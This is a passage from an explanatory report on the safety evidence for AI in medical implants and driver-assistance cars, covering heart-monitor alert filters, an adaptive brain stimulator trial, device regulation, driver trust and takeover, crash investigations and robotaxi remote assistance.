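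| Suspected rhythm | Episodes | Patients | False alerts removed | True alerts kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atrial fibrillation | 1,856 | 955 | 88.2% | 99.2% |
| Pause | 2,766 | 382 | 97.4% | 100.0% |

These are good results, but they cover only episodes that the implant had already flagged. The server cannot restore a pause that the implant never recorded. The perfect score for pauses is also weaker evidence if few of them were real. If a tenth of the 2,766 were real, the filter could still hide about 1% of real pauses, by the 3/n rule. The true uncertainty is larger, because each patient contributed about seven episodes on average.

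Another test avoided most of this repetition by using only one episode per patient for each type of diagnosis. In *Improved diagnostic performance of insertable cardiac monitors by an artificial intelligence-based algorithm*, a different company's software removed 215 of 283 false alarms but dismissed 7 of 516 real abnormalities, or 1.4%. The two tests used different recordings, so they do not show which product is better.

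Studies in ordinary use have mostly measured workload. Katapadi and colleagues compared 6,109 patients whose monitors had the filter with 13,211 whose monitors did not. They estimated that a clinic with 600 patients would receive 2,110 needless alerts a year with the filter and 5,078 without it, a reduction of 58%. However, the two groups had different models of monitor, some of them not made by Medtronic. The reduction was about 50% when the comparison was limited to Medtronic's own unfiltered monitors. Medtronic paid the paper's open-access fee and employs two of its authors. The study counted alerts that staff dismissed, so it could not detect real alerts that the filter had hidden.

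Alexander and colleagues followed 445 Scottish patients before and after their hospitals switched the filter on. Nearly all already had an older monitor, which needed no new hardware. Clinicians saw 4,261 alerts in the first period and 2,509 in the second. The filter hid 1,007 alerts in the second period, which accounts for only part of the fall of 1,752. The monitors also sent 745 fewer alerts before filtering, which may be partly because the second period was shorter than reported. The paper describes 12 months of follow-up from 25 May 2025 but was published on 22 April 2026, so either the start date or the length given for that period is wrong.

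The researchers did not assess patient outcomes, which are the most important evidence for safety. At the loss rate in the validation test, about eight of every 1,000 true fibrillation alerts would be hidden from the service receiving them. Whether this harmed any patients would depend on how long the episodes lasted and whether a later alert got through.

### An adaptive brain stimulator

Deep brain stimulation relieves the symptoms of Parkinson's disease by sending current through electrodes in the brain. Ordinary stimulators deliver a constant current, while Medtronic's adaptive version adjusts it as the patient's brain activity changes, for instance when a dose of medicine wears off.

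*Sensing data and methodology from the Adaptive DBS Algorithm for Personalized Therapy* (Stanslaski, Summers and colleagues, 2024) describes each step. The electrodes that deliver current also measure the combined activity of nearby brain cells, 250 times a second. The device calculates the strength of the rhythm in a 5-hertz-wide band that a clinician has chosen between 8 and 30 hertz. A stronger rhythm in this range tends to accompany worse symptoms.

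In the slower of two modes, the device compares that strength with an upper and a lower threshold. It raises the current when the strength is above the upper threshold, reduces it when the strength is below the lower one, and otherwise holds the current steady. To set the thresholds, the clinician first finds the lowest and highest currents that suit the patient. The upper threshold is the average strength over 30 seconds at the lowest current, and the lower threshold is the average at the highest current. Both thresholds therefore come from the patient's own data, but the clinician can see and change them.

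The device always keeps the current within the range the clinician has allowed. In the main trial, this range averaged 2.1 to 3.0 milliamps in the slower mode, so a wrong decision typically changed the current by at most 0.9 milliamps. The faster mode has a single threshold and can cross the range in a quarter of a second. By default, the slower mode takes two and a half minutes to raise the current and five minutes to lower it.

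Outside the clinic, the device stores the strength of the rhythm as ten-minute averages for up to 60 days. Patients can also trigger a 30-second recording of the whole frequency range when they notice a problem. The averages can show that the current falls at night, but not why it jumped at a particular moment.

### What the stimulator's trial found

The trial, ADAPT-PD, enrolled 85 people at ten centres. All already had the implant and were doing well on constant stimulation. FDA based its main analysis on 45 of them, who spent about a month in each adaptive mode that suited them. If both modes suited a participant, the researchers randomised the order. Participants did not know which adaptive mode they had, but they knew when they had moved from constant to adaptive stimulation, so their expectations could have affected what they reported.

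Participants kept diaries of the hours when their symptoms were under control without troublesome involuntary movements. A participant counted as a success if these hours fell by no more than two a day compared with constant stimulation. That limit is generous, since the FDA regards a gain of one hour a day as clinically significant.

Medtronic also changed the limit to two hours after the data were in, which ruled out a formal statistical test. It had originally planned to calculate the limit from the spread of the trial's own results, but FDA found that this made a false positive result too likely.

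| Result | Faster mode | Slower mode |
|---|---|---|
| Successes among those who found the mode acceptable | 79% | 91% |
| Successes when those who tried and rejected it also count | 64% | 79% |
| Average change in good hours per day | +0.6 | +1.3 |
| Preferred it to constant stimulation | 67% | 70% |

The published abstract, *Long-Term Personalized Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease* (2025), gives only the higher success rates. The lower rates are more relevant to a patient deciding whether to try adaptive stimulation, because nobody knows in advance who will reject it. After the comparison, 44 of the 45 participants chose to stay on an adaptive mode, but quality-of-life scores showed no clinically significant change over the following year.

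The main harms were worse Parkinson's symptoms, involuntary movements and tremor. During the set-up period of up to two months, 39 of 70 participants had a problem related to stimulation, compared with 4 of 85 in the earlier period on constant stimulation. Set-up lasted longer and involved deliberate adjustments, so the comparison exaggerates the risk of use after set-up. In the evaluation that followed, 17 of 60 had such a problem. Reprogramming, changing modes or pausing the adaptive function resolved most of these problems. FDA's tables also list two serious device-related events late in the trial, a fall and a spinal fracture in the same person.

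FDA approved adaptive stimulation in February 2025 for carefully selected patients, but said the trial could not establish whether it works better than constant stimulation. The agency gave weight to the clinician's limits on the current and to the option of returning to constant stimulation. The case for safety therefore rests at least as much on those limits as on the accuracy of the thresholds.

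A later study, *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease*, followed eight patients on the commercial device. Three had a significant individual improvement in well-being and movement, and six chose to keep the adaptive mode. The patients knew which treatment they were getting. In some cases, interference in the signal made the device adapt wrongly.

### Three million decisions a year

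When real events are rare, most of an implant's detections can be false, as with a car's monitor for unfamiliar scenes. Suppose an implant judges its signal every 10 seconds. In a year it makes

6 × 60 × 24 × 365 = 3,153,600

decisions. Suppose also that its specificity, the share of event-free windows that it correctly leaves alone, is 99.99%. It will then make about 315 false detections a year. If the patient has five real events and the device detects them all, only 5 of its 320 detections, or 1.6%, are real.

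Measured specificity is often lower than 99.99%. *Atrial fibrillation detection performance of an insertable cardiac monitor* reports a specificity of 99.3% for an Abbott monitor, measured by duration, so the monitor wrongly flags about ten minutes of each day without fibrillation. Of the time it flagged in the study, 97.4% was real fibrillation. These figures imply that fibrillation made up about a fifth of the recorded time, a high share because the study enrolled people already known to have it. For someone in fibrillation 0.1% of the time, only about 12% of the flagged time would be real fibrillation.

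One remedy is to act only when several windows in a row agree. If c is the chance that one false window leads straight into another, and the device waits for k windows, the expected number of false treatments a year is

315 × cᵏ⁻¹.

If errors are independent, c is 0.0001. But a loose electrode or a tense muscle can disturb many windows in a row, so c may be far higher. The last column of the table uses an assumed value of 0.5 for c.

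| Windows that must agree | Added delay | False treatments a year, independent errors | False treatments a year, c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 315 | 315 |
| 2 | 10 seconds | 0.03 | 158 |
| 3 | 20 seconds | 0.000003 | 79 |
| 6 | 50 seconds | Practically none | 10 |

A second window almost eliminates independent errors but only halves persistent ones. A developer who assumed the errors were independent would expect one false treatment in about 32 years, but the patient might get three a week. Engineers therefore need to measure c on long recordings from daily life, where patients move and electrodes shift.

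Waiting also delays treatment of real events. If the detector recognises 95% of windows during an event, and its errors are independent, it recognises all of the first three in only 0.95³, or 86%, of events. Treatment takes longer in the rest. A person in a lethal rhythm can lose consciousness within seconds, so a 50-second delay needs strong justification.

Some delay can still be worthwhile, because many fast rhythms end by themselves and a device that waits can avoid treating them. MADIT-RIT, a trial of 1,500 people with defibrillators that Arthur Moss and colleagues published in 2012, compared the usual 2.5-second wait with longer ones. In one group, devices waited 60 seconds at moderately fast heart rates but only 2.5 seconds at the fastest. Patients in that group were about three-quarters less likely to receive a first inappropriate treatment than those with the usual wait. They also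 died less often, though chance could explain that difference.

Medtronic's brain stimulator uses the same principle over shorter periods. The rhythm must stay beyond the threshold for 0.2 to 0.5 seconds before the current changes in the faster mode, and for 1.2 to 2 seconds in the slower mode. These timers filter out some interference from movement and heartbeats, but they would do little against interference that lasts a minute. The slow change in current and the clinician's limits protect better against that.

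### Why the evidence is thinner than for cars

Implant trials produce far less data than robotaxi fleets. The main analysis of ADAPT-PD covered 75 one-month trials, each of one mode, or about six patient-years. The shortage is worse for rare events. By the 3/n rule, testers need about 300 events without a miss to show that a detector misses fewer than 1% of them. If each patient has five events a year, that takes at least 60 patient-years.

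The signal also varies between patients and over time. At screening, clinicians found no usable brain rhythm in 12 of the 85 people enrolled in ADAPT-PD. Medication changes the signal too. Stanslaski and colleagues found that the strongest rhythm was in the lowest part of the range in 31% of recordings without medication and 21% of those with it. A threshold set in one state can therefore be wrong in the other, so the trial's clinicians tested both. They cannot test in advance for the effects of later scarring or worsening disease.

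Limited logs make failures hard to study afterwards. Engineers can replay a recorded drive, but ten-minute averages are too coarse to replay a stimulator's decisions. Even full recordings would not show how the brain rhythm would have responded to different stimulation, a limit they would share with recorded drives.

Hardware faults are far harder to correct in a patient than in a car, because replacing a brain electrode requires another operation, with a risk of bleeding and infection. Designers must therefore choose the sensor, memory and battery years before they know what later software will need. Most people in ADAPT-PD had older electrodes that Medtronic had not designed for measuring brain signals. Battery life also limits how often a device can check the brain signal. The faster mode delivered 15% less stimulation energy than constant stimulation but shortened battery life by a median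 of 4% a year, partly because it sampled the signal four times as often as the slower mode.

### Standards for the maker

ISO 14971, whose third edition dates from 2019, covers risk management for all medical devices. The maker lists hazards, estimates the risk from each, reduces it, judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and keeps checking these judgements once the device is in use. For a given severity of harm, the probability is

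P = P₁ × P₂,

where P₁ is the probability that a dangerous situation arises and P₂ the probability that it then causes harm. For the heart-monitor filter, a hidden true alert is the dangerous situation. A better network lowers P₁. The rule that long episodes always reach a clinician lowers P₂, because the alerts that remain open to error are less likely to be the most harmful ones. The standard leaves it to the maker to decide what risk is acceptable.

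IEC 62304, published in 2006 and amended in 2015, covers how makers develop and maintain software. It divides software into three classes by the worst harm a failure could cause. Class C, for possible death or serious injury, requires the most detailed design and testing, and a defibrillator's decision to shock belongs there. This work depends on engineers being able to divide software into units and check each against its design. They can do this for the code that runs a neural network but not for its weights. A 2023 guide, AAMI TIR34971, helps makers apply ISO 14971 to machine learning, including to hazards from biased data or changes in use.

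FDA's broader draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (January 2025), covers the whole life of a learned function and includes a sample "model card", a short summary of a model for its users. FDA put the final version on its "B-list" of guidance that it intends to publish as resources permit. Its guidance documents are nonbinding recommendations.

### Changing the software after approval

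A maker that improves a learned function must ordinarily ask FDA to review each significant change. However, the maker can submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. Once FDA has authorised both, the maker may make the changes described in the plan without a new application for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). Congress gave FDA the power to authorise these plans in 2022. FDA reissued its current guidance on them, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), in August 2025.

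According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan for AI-enabled device software*, a predetermined change control plan describes the intended changes, explains how the maker will develop, test and introduce them, and assesses their effects.

A maker might want to retrain a heart-monitor filter each year on newly labelled recordings. The plan could allow new weights but keep the same monitors, patients, outputs and bypass rules. It could also require a test on 2,000 true fibrillation episodes that the developers have never seen, each from a different patient. If the maker must show with 95% confidence that the filter hides fewer than 1.5% of true alerts, the new version may hide at most 20 of the 2,000. A version with the 0.8% loss rate from AccuRhythm's validation test would hide 16 on average and pass about 87% of the time.

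The plan would need similar limits for pauses and for each important group of patients. It should also state how the maker will restore the old version if the new one performs worse in use. FDA would still have to judge whether 1.5% is acceptable, just as carmakers have to justify how many pedestrians a detector may miss.

A change control plan could not let the maker use the same network to decide when a defibrillator should shock, because the plan has to keep the device within its intended use. The network might hardly change, but its purpose would change from sorting alerts for a clinician to treating a patient. A false positive would then give the patient a painful shock instead of giving the clinician a few minutes' work. The maker would need a new application and new clinical evidence for this change.

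The adaptive stimulator shows that the amount of new code is a poor guide to how much evidence a change needs. Medtronic had already put the adaptive function, switched off, into implants that FDA approved in 2020. Activating it required no surgery or physical change to the implant. FDA still required a new application with clinical data, because the device would now adjust treatment by itself. FDA also excluded use in patients with two stimulators, which the trial had not tested, because one stimulator could register the other's pulses as brain activity.

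### The European position

In the European Union, medical devices with AI must meet both the medical device regulation and the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Taylor Wessing, a law firm, reports that a political agreement in May 2026 confirmed that such devices are covered by the Act's "high-risk" rules, which include requirements for data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. The resulting amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these rules for AI in regulated products until 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. MedTech Europe, the device makers' trade association, had asked for the delay.

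Until then, the medical device regulation is the main source of obligations. For a high-risk implant, an independent assessment organisation called a notified body must examine the maker's evidence before sale and review significant changes. Similar to the American plans, the AI Act does not require a new assessment for changes to a system that continues to learn after sale, if the maker specified those changes in advance and the original assessment included them. The notified body must still review significant changes under the medical device regulation.

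The overlap may not last. DQS's *The "Stop-the-Clock" Mechanism Takes Shape*, written before the Omnibus became law, describes a separate proposal from the European Commission's health department to remove medical devices from the high-risk rules altogether. That proposal was still under negotiation at the time, so a company that starts a trial of a learned implant now cannot be sure which requirements will apply when the trial ends.

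## Trust and the driver who supervises

Unlike an implant, a Level 2 car has a human supervisor while it operates. The driver has to know when the car needs help and take over in time.

### Calibrated trust

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as an attitude. A person who trusts an agent, human or automated, expects it to help them achieve a goal in a situation where the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, and it does not always follow trust. A driver may trust lane-keeping completely and still not bother to switch it on for a two-minute trip.

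Trust is calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Overtrust exceeds the system's abilities and leads to misuse, Parasuraman and Riley's (1997) term for relying on automation too much. Distrust falls short of those abilities and leads to disuse, or neglecting automation that would help. Lee and See give examples of both. When an automated navigation system malfunctioned on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit. For a driver, reading messages on the motorway while relying on driver assistance is misuse, and turning off automatic emergency braking after two false alarms is disuse.

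A driver can have the right amount of trust on average and still be in danger, so Lee and See add two more qualities of trust, resolution and specificity. Trust has good resolution if it changes substantially when the system's ability does. If a driver knows that a car steers well on motorways but trusts it just as much when low sun shines into its cameras, the driver's trust has poor resolution. Trust is specific if it applies to a particular function or moment instead of the whole car.

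Lee and See divide the information that trust in automation is based on into performance (what the automation does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). Drivers can understand how a simple cruise control works, but almost nobody can understand how a large neural network works. Drivers therefore have to judge the network by the miles they have seen it drive and by what the maker tells them.

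### Thousands of good miles

Those miles are poor evidence about rare errors. Suppose a driver has covered 5,000 miles with the system on and seen no dangerous error. By the 3/n rule, this rules out only rates above

3 / 5,000 = 1 error per 1,667 miles

with 95% confidence. If the true rate were one in 10,000 miles, the driver would still have a 61% chance of seeing nothing wrong. To learn from experience alone that the car could match the average of 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles without supervision, the driver would need about 900,000 clean miles, or 70 years of driving at 13,000 miles a year.

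RAPS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter for specialists in medical regulation, uses the same problem to warn device makers. In its example, a Level 2 car might go 100,000 km before an accident, and by then its driver may no longer be paying enough attention to take over.

Telling drivers about a system's weakness helps less if they never experience it. In a 2013 experiment, Matthias Beggiato and Josef Krems gave 51 people different descriptions of the same adaptive cruise control, then had them use it in a simulator three times over six weeks. Failures did not reduce trust if the description had mentioned them. But participants tended to forget limitations that they had read about and never experienced. The most dangerous limitations often show up so rarely that drivers may never experience them.

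### Taking back control

Suppose the car ahead changes lanes and reveals a stationary vehicle. The driver has to notice the vehicle, understand that their own car will not brake for it, decide whether to brake or steer, and act. Distraction mostly makes the driver slower to notice the vehicle, and overtrust makes them slower to understand that their car will not brake.

In 2019 Bo Zhang and colleagues pooled 129 studies of how long people take to resume control. The studies' average times ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds, with a mean of 2.7 seconds. Drivers took longer if they were holding a phone or looking at another task. They were faster in urgent situations, after practice, and when the alert included a sound or vibration. Individuals vary even more than these averages. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 people in a simulator to take over when there was no emergency,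 and they took from about 2 to 26 seconds.

The table converts these times into distances. The braking distances use the rate from the crossing example, 5.6 m/s².

| Speed | Travelled in 2.7 seconds | Travelled in 10 seconds | Then needed to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h (37 mph) | 45 m | 167 m | 25 m |
| 71 km/h (44 mph) | 53 m | 197 m | 35 m |
| 113 km/h (70 mph) | 85 m | 313 m | 87 m |

An average driver at 70 mph therefore needs about 170 metres, and one who reacts slowly needs 400. These figures are optimistic for Level 2, because most of the studies started timing at the car's takeover request, and a Level 2 car that has failed to detect an obstacle will not issue one for it.

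A 2018 test-track study by Trent Victor and colleagues comes closer to the real task. Drivers supervised a very reliable car for 30 minutes, and then the vehicle ahead moved aside to reveal a stationary car or a garbage bag. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) hit the object while looking at it, including some who had been explicitly told about the system's limits. They had noticed the obstacle but expected the car to deal with it.

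Crash data are consistent with this. In 2024 NHTSA reported on crashes involving Autopilot, Tesla's older driver-assistance system. In 59 of the 109 crashes with enough data, an attentive driver could have seen the hazard for at least five seconds beforehand. The agency looked only at crashes, so its figures don't show how often other drivers took over in time.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV controlled by Uber's experimental driving system killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The system was eventually meant to do all the driving, but during tests it depended on an operator in the driver's seat, whose job was much like a Level 2 driver's. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash.

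| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches several times between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | It changes to "other" and plans to steer around a stationary object |
| 1.2 | It changes back to "bicycle", recognises an emergency and starts a one-second wait |
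| 0.2 | The car starts to slow down gradually and sounds an alert |
| 0.02 | The operator takes the wheel |

The sensors thus found Herzberg when the car was about 110 metres away. But *Blind Spot*, an account published by DeepLearning.AI, explains that the software restarted its tracking each time it reclassified her, so it did not recognise that she was moving into the car's path. Smart Cities Dive reported that the software also failed to predict she would cross, because she was not at a crosswalk. Frame-by-frame scoring would have given the detector credit for most of those seconds.

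Uber's engineers had added the one-second wait to prevent false alarms from causing violent, unnecessary braking. They had also turned off Volvo's own emergency braking while their system was driving. By 1.2 seconds before impact, it was too late to stop, but braking at 7 m/s² from then would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to about 17 mph, ignoring the time the brakes take to build up force. Uber relied on the operator to handle emergencies, but the system alerted her only a fifth of a second before the crash.

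The operator was watching a video on a mobile device, according to Fortune (2019), and looked away from the road for most of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for assessing risks poorly, overseeing its operators ineffectively and doing too little about their complacency. Less than five months earlier, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Its self-driving unit had no separate safety division and no formal safety plan. The cars had cameras facing the operators, but managers seldom checked the recordings.

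Parasuraman and Riley's term for this kind of decision is automation "abuse", by which they mean automating a task without due regard for the effect on human performance. This leaves people with whatever duties the machine cannot handle. Uber's operator was a trained professional, so it would be optimistic to expect more of ordinary car owners on their commute.

### What drivers do with their attention

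Field studies show that drivers pay less attention as they get used to partial automation. Ian Reagan and colleagues at IIHS lent cars to 20 people for a month. Those with Volvo's Level 2 system were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement at the end of the month as at the beginning. Once used to the system, they were 12 times as likely to have both hands off the wheel as when driving manually. The sample was small, but a 2019 study for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety found a similar pattern. Owners accustomed to such systems were nearly twice as likely to be distracted with the systems on as with them off, while people new to the technology were not.

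By contrast, 21 Tesla owners studied by Lex Fridman and colleagues at MIT used Autopilot for about a third of their miles and took over in time in the difficult situations the researchers examined. The researchers suggested that the owners stayed alert partly because they encountered the system's limits so often. If so, the result may not hold for a later system that makes far fewer errors.

Two fatal crashes in early 2024 involved BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free Level 2 system, and killed three people in total. Shepardson reported for Reuters that in both crashes, one in San Antonio and one in Philadelphia, a Ford hit a stationary vehicle at highway speed and the driver did not try to brake. The NTSB investigated both in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) and concluded that overreliance on the automation had contributed. Each car had a driver-monitoring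 system, but it missed glances away from the road, according to CNN (2026). The Philadelphia driver was also drunk, so that crash is weaker evidence of how automation affects sober drivers.

In March 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) rated the safeguards of 14 Level 2 systems, including how well they watch the driver's eyes and hands and how their warnings escalate. It rated one system acceptable, two marginal and eleven poor. The poor systems included Ford's BlueCruise and Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving. None of the 14 met all the requirements for driver monitoring.

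### Supervised Full Self-Driving

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, brakes and makes turns on city streets, but it is a Level 2 system, so the driver must pay attention throughout. NHTSA is pursuing two lines of inquiry into whether drivers can realistically do that.

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as glare and airborne dust. Tesla's FSD relies on cameras alone and has software meant to detect when visibility is too poor for them. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, this software did not detect the problem or did not warn the driver until immediately before impact. FSD also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla began work on an update in June 2024, seven months after the fatal crash, and told the agency that the update might have affected three of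 the nine crashes. Gaps in Tesla's data could have led to under-reporting of crashes.

In March 2026 the agency upgraded the investigation, which now covers about 3.2 million vehicles (NHTSA, 2026). In its July letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), the agency notes that the drivers may not have known that FSD was impaired or that they had to intervene. In Lee and See's terms, these drivers had no way to lower their trust when the system's ability fell.

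The other inquiry is about breaking traffic laws. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In some, the car stopped at a red light and then drove into the intersection before the light changed. In others, it moved into an oncoming lane with little notice. A driver who has watched the car stop correctly has good reason to relax, so NHTSA is examining whether drivers had enough warning or time to respond. The count includes unverified complaints, and a rate can't be calculated from it without mileage data.

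Reports that a system was "engaged" in a crash also need careful reading. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) found three such reports in federal filings that November. A month earlier, *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) had described another, in which a Tesla killed a man in New Jersey. Tesla had redacted details in the federal record, so outsiders cannot tell what the system or the driver did. Those details can change how a crash is explained. After a Tesla hit a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman, the NTSB found that the driver had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down (*Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*, Law360).

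### The Benavides verdict

A Florida jury has considered how far a carmaker is responsible when a driver trusts its automation too much. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent down to pick it up. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

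In August 2025 the jury assigned Tesla 33% of the fault. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, Tesla's share of about $129 million in compensation was roughly $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla's marketing had led drivers to expect too much of Autopilot. Tesla blamed McGee, whose foot on the accelerator had overridden the car's speed control.

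The trial judge upheld the verdict on 20 February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it (Bolado, 2026, *Tesla Can't Escape $243M Autopilot Crash Verdict*). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. In July, Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief supporting Tesla, as did business groups. *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026) argues that the punitive award has no legal basis when the jury found the driver primarily responsible. *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026) lists the appeal as pending. The verdict concerns one driver and one version of Autopilot, so it doesn't establish how often marketing causes overtrust.

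### What might calibrate trust

Driver monitoring can keep a driver's eyes on the road, as the reminders in Victor's experiment did, but the same experiment shows that watching the road does not ensure that the driver responds. Drivers also adapt to the warnings. In a 2024 IIHS study, 14 people drove about 12,000 miles with Autopilot and set off 3,858 attention warnings. They learned to respond quickly, usually by nudging the wheel, and then often went back to what they had been doing. Cameras that track gaze are harder to get around than a sensor in the steering wheel, although BlueCruise's camera still missed glances away from the road.

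Showing drivers the system's uncertainty addresses trust more directly. Tove Helldin and colleagues (2013) had 59 people supervise a simulated car in snow, and continuously showed some of them how well the car could drive itself. That group trusted the car less and took over faster when necessary, even though they spent more time looking away from the road. Alexander Kunze and colleagues (2019) also found that an uncertainty display made take-overs safer, but it increased drivers' workload. Both experiments used simulators in which the car's estimate of its own ability was accurate. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, FSD did not detect that its cameras were impaired, so a display based on the same software would have shown nothing unusual.

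Explanations can help people drive more safely, but they can also create trust that a system has not earned. In a simulator study of automatic braking by Jeamin Koo and colleagues (2015), drivers who heard only what the car was doing ("The car is braking") drove poorly. Those who heard only the reason ("Obstacle ahead") drove better, and those who heard both drove most safely but liked the messages least. Mary Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) asked people to find camouflaged soldiers in photographs with the help of an automatic aid. People who saw the aid make mistakes stopped trusting it. Learning why it might err restored their trust, even when the aid did not deserve it.

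A system's name affects what people believe it can do. In a survey of more than 2,000 drivers by IIHS's Eric Teoh, 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using a system called "Autopilot", compared with 33% or fewer for four other names. The AAA Foundation described one system to some people as "AutonoDrive", with a briefing that stressed its benefits, and to others as "DriveAssist", with a briefing that stressed its limits. Of the people who heard about AutonoDrive, 42% overestimated what it could do, compared with 11% of those who heard about DriveAssist. That experiment cannot separate the effect of the name from that of the briefing, and neither study measured whether the beliefs changed how people drove. A better name costs little, but a month of uneventful driving could easily outweigh its effect on what drivers believe.

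Drivers could learn from published safety data what they can't learn from their own experience, provided the comparison is fair. Tesla has long reported more miles between crashes with its driver-assistance systems on than the US average. But people use these systems mostly on motorways, where there are fewer crashes per mile, and Teslas are newer than the average car. When Noah Goodall adjusted Autopilot's figures for road type and drivers' ages in 2023, the apparent advantage largely disappeared. Even correct figures would be averages, so a driver would learn little from them about how FSD copes with glare.

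### Better automation, worse supervision

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that automating most of a job leaves people with the hardest part and takes away their practice at it. For a supervised car, the rate of crashes caused by the system's errors is

c = f × m,

where f is the rate of dangerous errors and m the share that the driver fails to correct. Suppose an early version makes one such error per 1,000 miles, and its wary driver misses one in 1,000 of them. That gives one crash per million miles. An improved version makes a tenth as many errors, but its driver has relaxed and misses one in 50. It crashes twice per million miles, so the better system is twice as dangerous.

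Experiments support the assumption that m rises. In 2014, Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments on automation of various tasks. More automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but people coped worse when the automation failed. The studies do not show whether m rises faster than f falls in real cars. But m cannot exceed 1, so if errors become as rare as one per 10 million miles, the system causes at most one crash in that distance, even if the driver is asleep. The danger is greatest before errors become that rare, when they are still frequent enough to matter but no longer keep drivers alert.

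Defenders of supervised systems reply that an imperfect driver and an imperfect system together can still crash less than the driver alone. The evidence is strong for automatic emergency braking, which roughly halves front-to-rear crashes according to IIHS research. However, emergency braking leaves the driving to the human and acts only when the human has failed. A Level 2 system steers and controls speed while the human watches for its failures, so its benefit needs separate evidence.

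That evidence is weak so far. In 2017 NHTSA reported that crashes in Teslas fell by almost 40% after the company added automatic steering. Two years later, the consultancy Quality Control Systems obtained the data and found that mileage was missing for most of the cars. The crash rate had risen by 59% among the 5,714 cars with complete records, but that group is too small and unrepresentative to settle the question. In 2024 IIHS and its sister institute compared insurance claims and crashes for Nissan and BMW cars, and found no convincing evidence that Level 2 features prevented crashes beyond those that simpler safety features already prevented. Nissans with the Level 2 system had fewer crashes of some types, but this was also true on slow roads where drivers were unlikely to be using it.

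A fair test of FSD would compare crashes per mile with the system on and off, on the same kinds of road and in the same cars. In its July letter, NHTSA asks Tesla for some of the data needed, including the monthly mileage in each driving mode since July 2024.

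## Remote assistance for driverless cars

A Level 4 car has nobody on board to correct its mistakes, but it can request help from a person elsewhere. In this arrangement, called remote assistance, the person supplies information or advice and the car still does the driving. Unlike the driver of a Level 2 car, a remote assistant does not monitor the journey and usually first sees a situation when the car requests help.

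### How a car asks for help

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes how the company's remote assistance works. The car sends a request to a human assistant when a situation is ambiguous to its software. For example, traffic cones at a building site may be arranged so oddly that it isn't clear which lane they close, so the car asks the assistant to confirm. The assistant sees live video from the car's outside cameras and a three-dimensional picture of what the software has detected, and can rewind the video to see how the situation arose.

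Most exchanges consist of a question and an answer. An assistant can also mark a lane as closed, ask the car to use a particular lane or, in the most complex cases, propose a path. In one of Waymo's examples, the assistant suggests that the car make room for a truck on a narrow, blocked street by using a private driveway, which Waymo's cars normally avoid. The car keeps processing its own sensor data throughout, and Waymo says that its cars resolve the vast majority of such situations without help. If the car can't continue at all, staff go and collect it.

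Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 assistants are on duty worldwide at any time for some 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. The fleet drives over four million miles a week, or about 340 miles for each hour that an assistant is on duty. These figures give little indication of how often the cars need help. If a request takes 30 seconds, assistants who were always busy would handle one for every 3 miles driven, while assistants who were busy 5% of the time would handle one for every 57 miles.

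### Advice and remote driving

In remote driving, a person steers, brakes and accelerates from a distance. If the video is delayed by a quarter of a second, a car at 60 km/h travels 4.2 metres before the driver sees what its cameras recorded. Delay is less dangerous in remote assistance because the car's own software still brakes for obstacles. A late answer from the assistant usually keeps the car stopped for longer, but the answer can also be out of date when it arrives.

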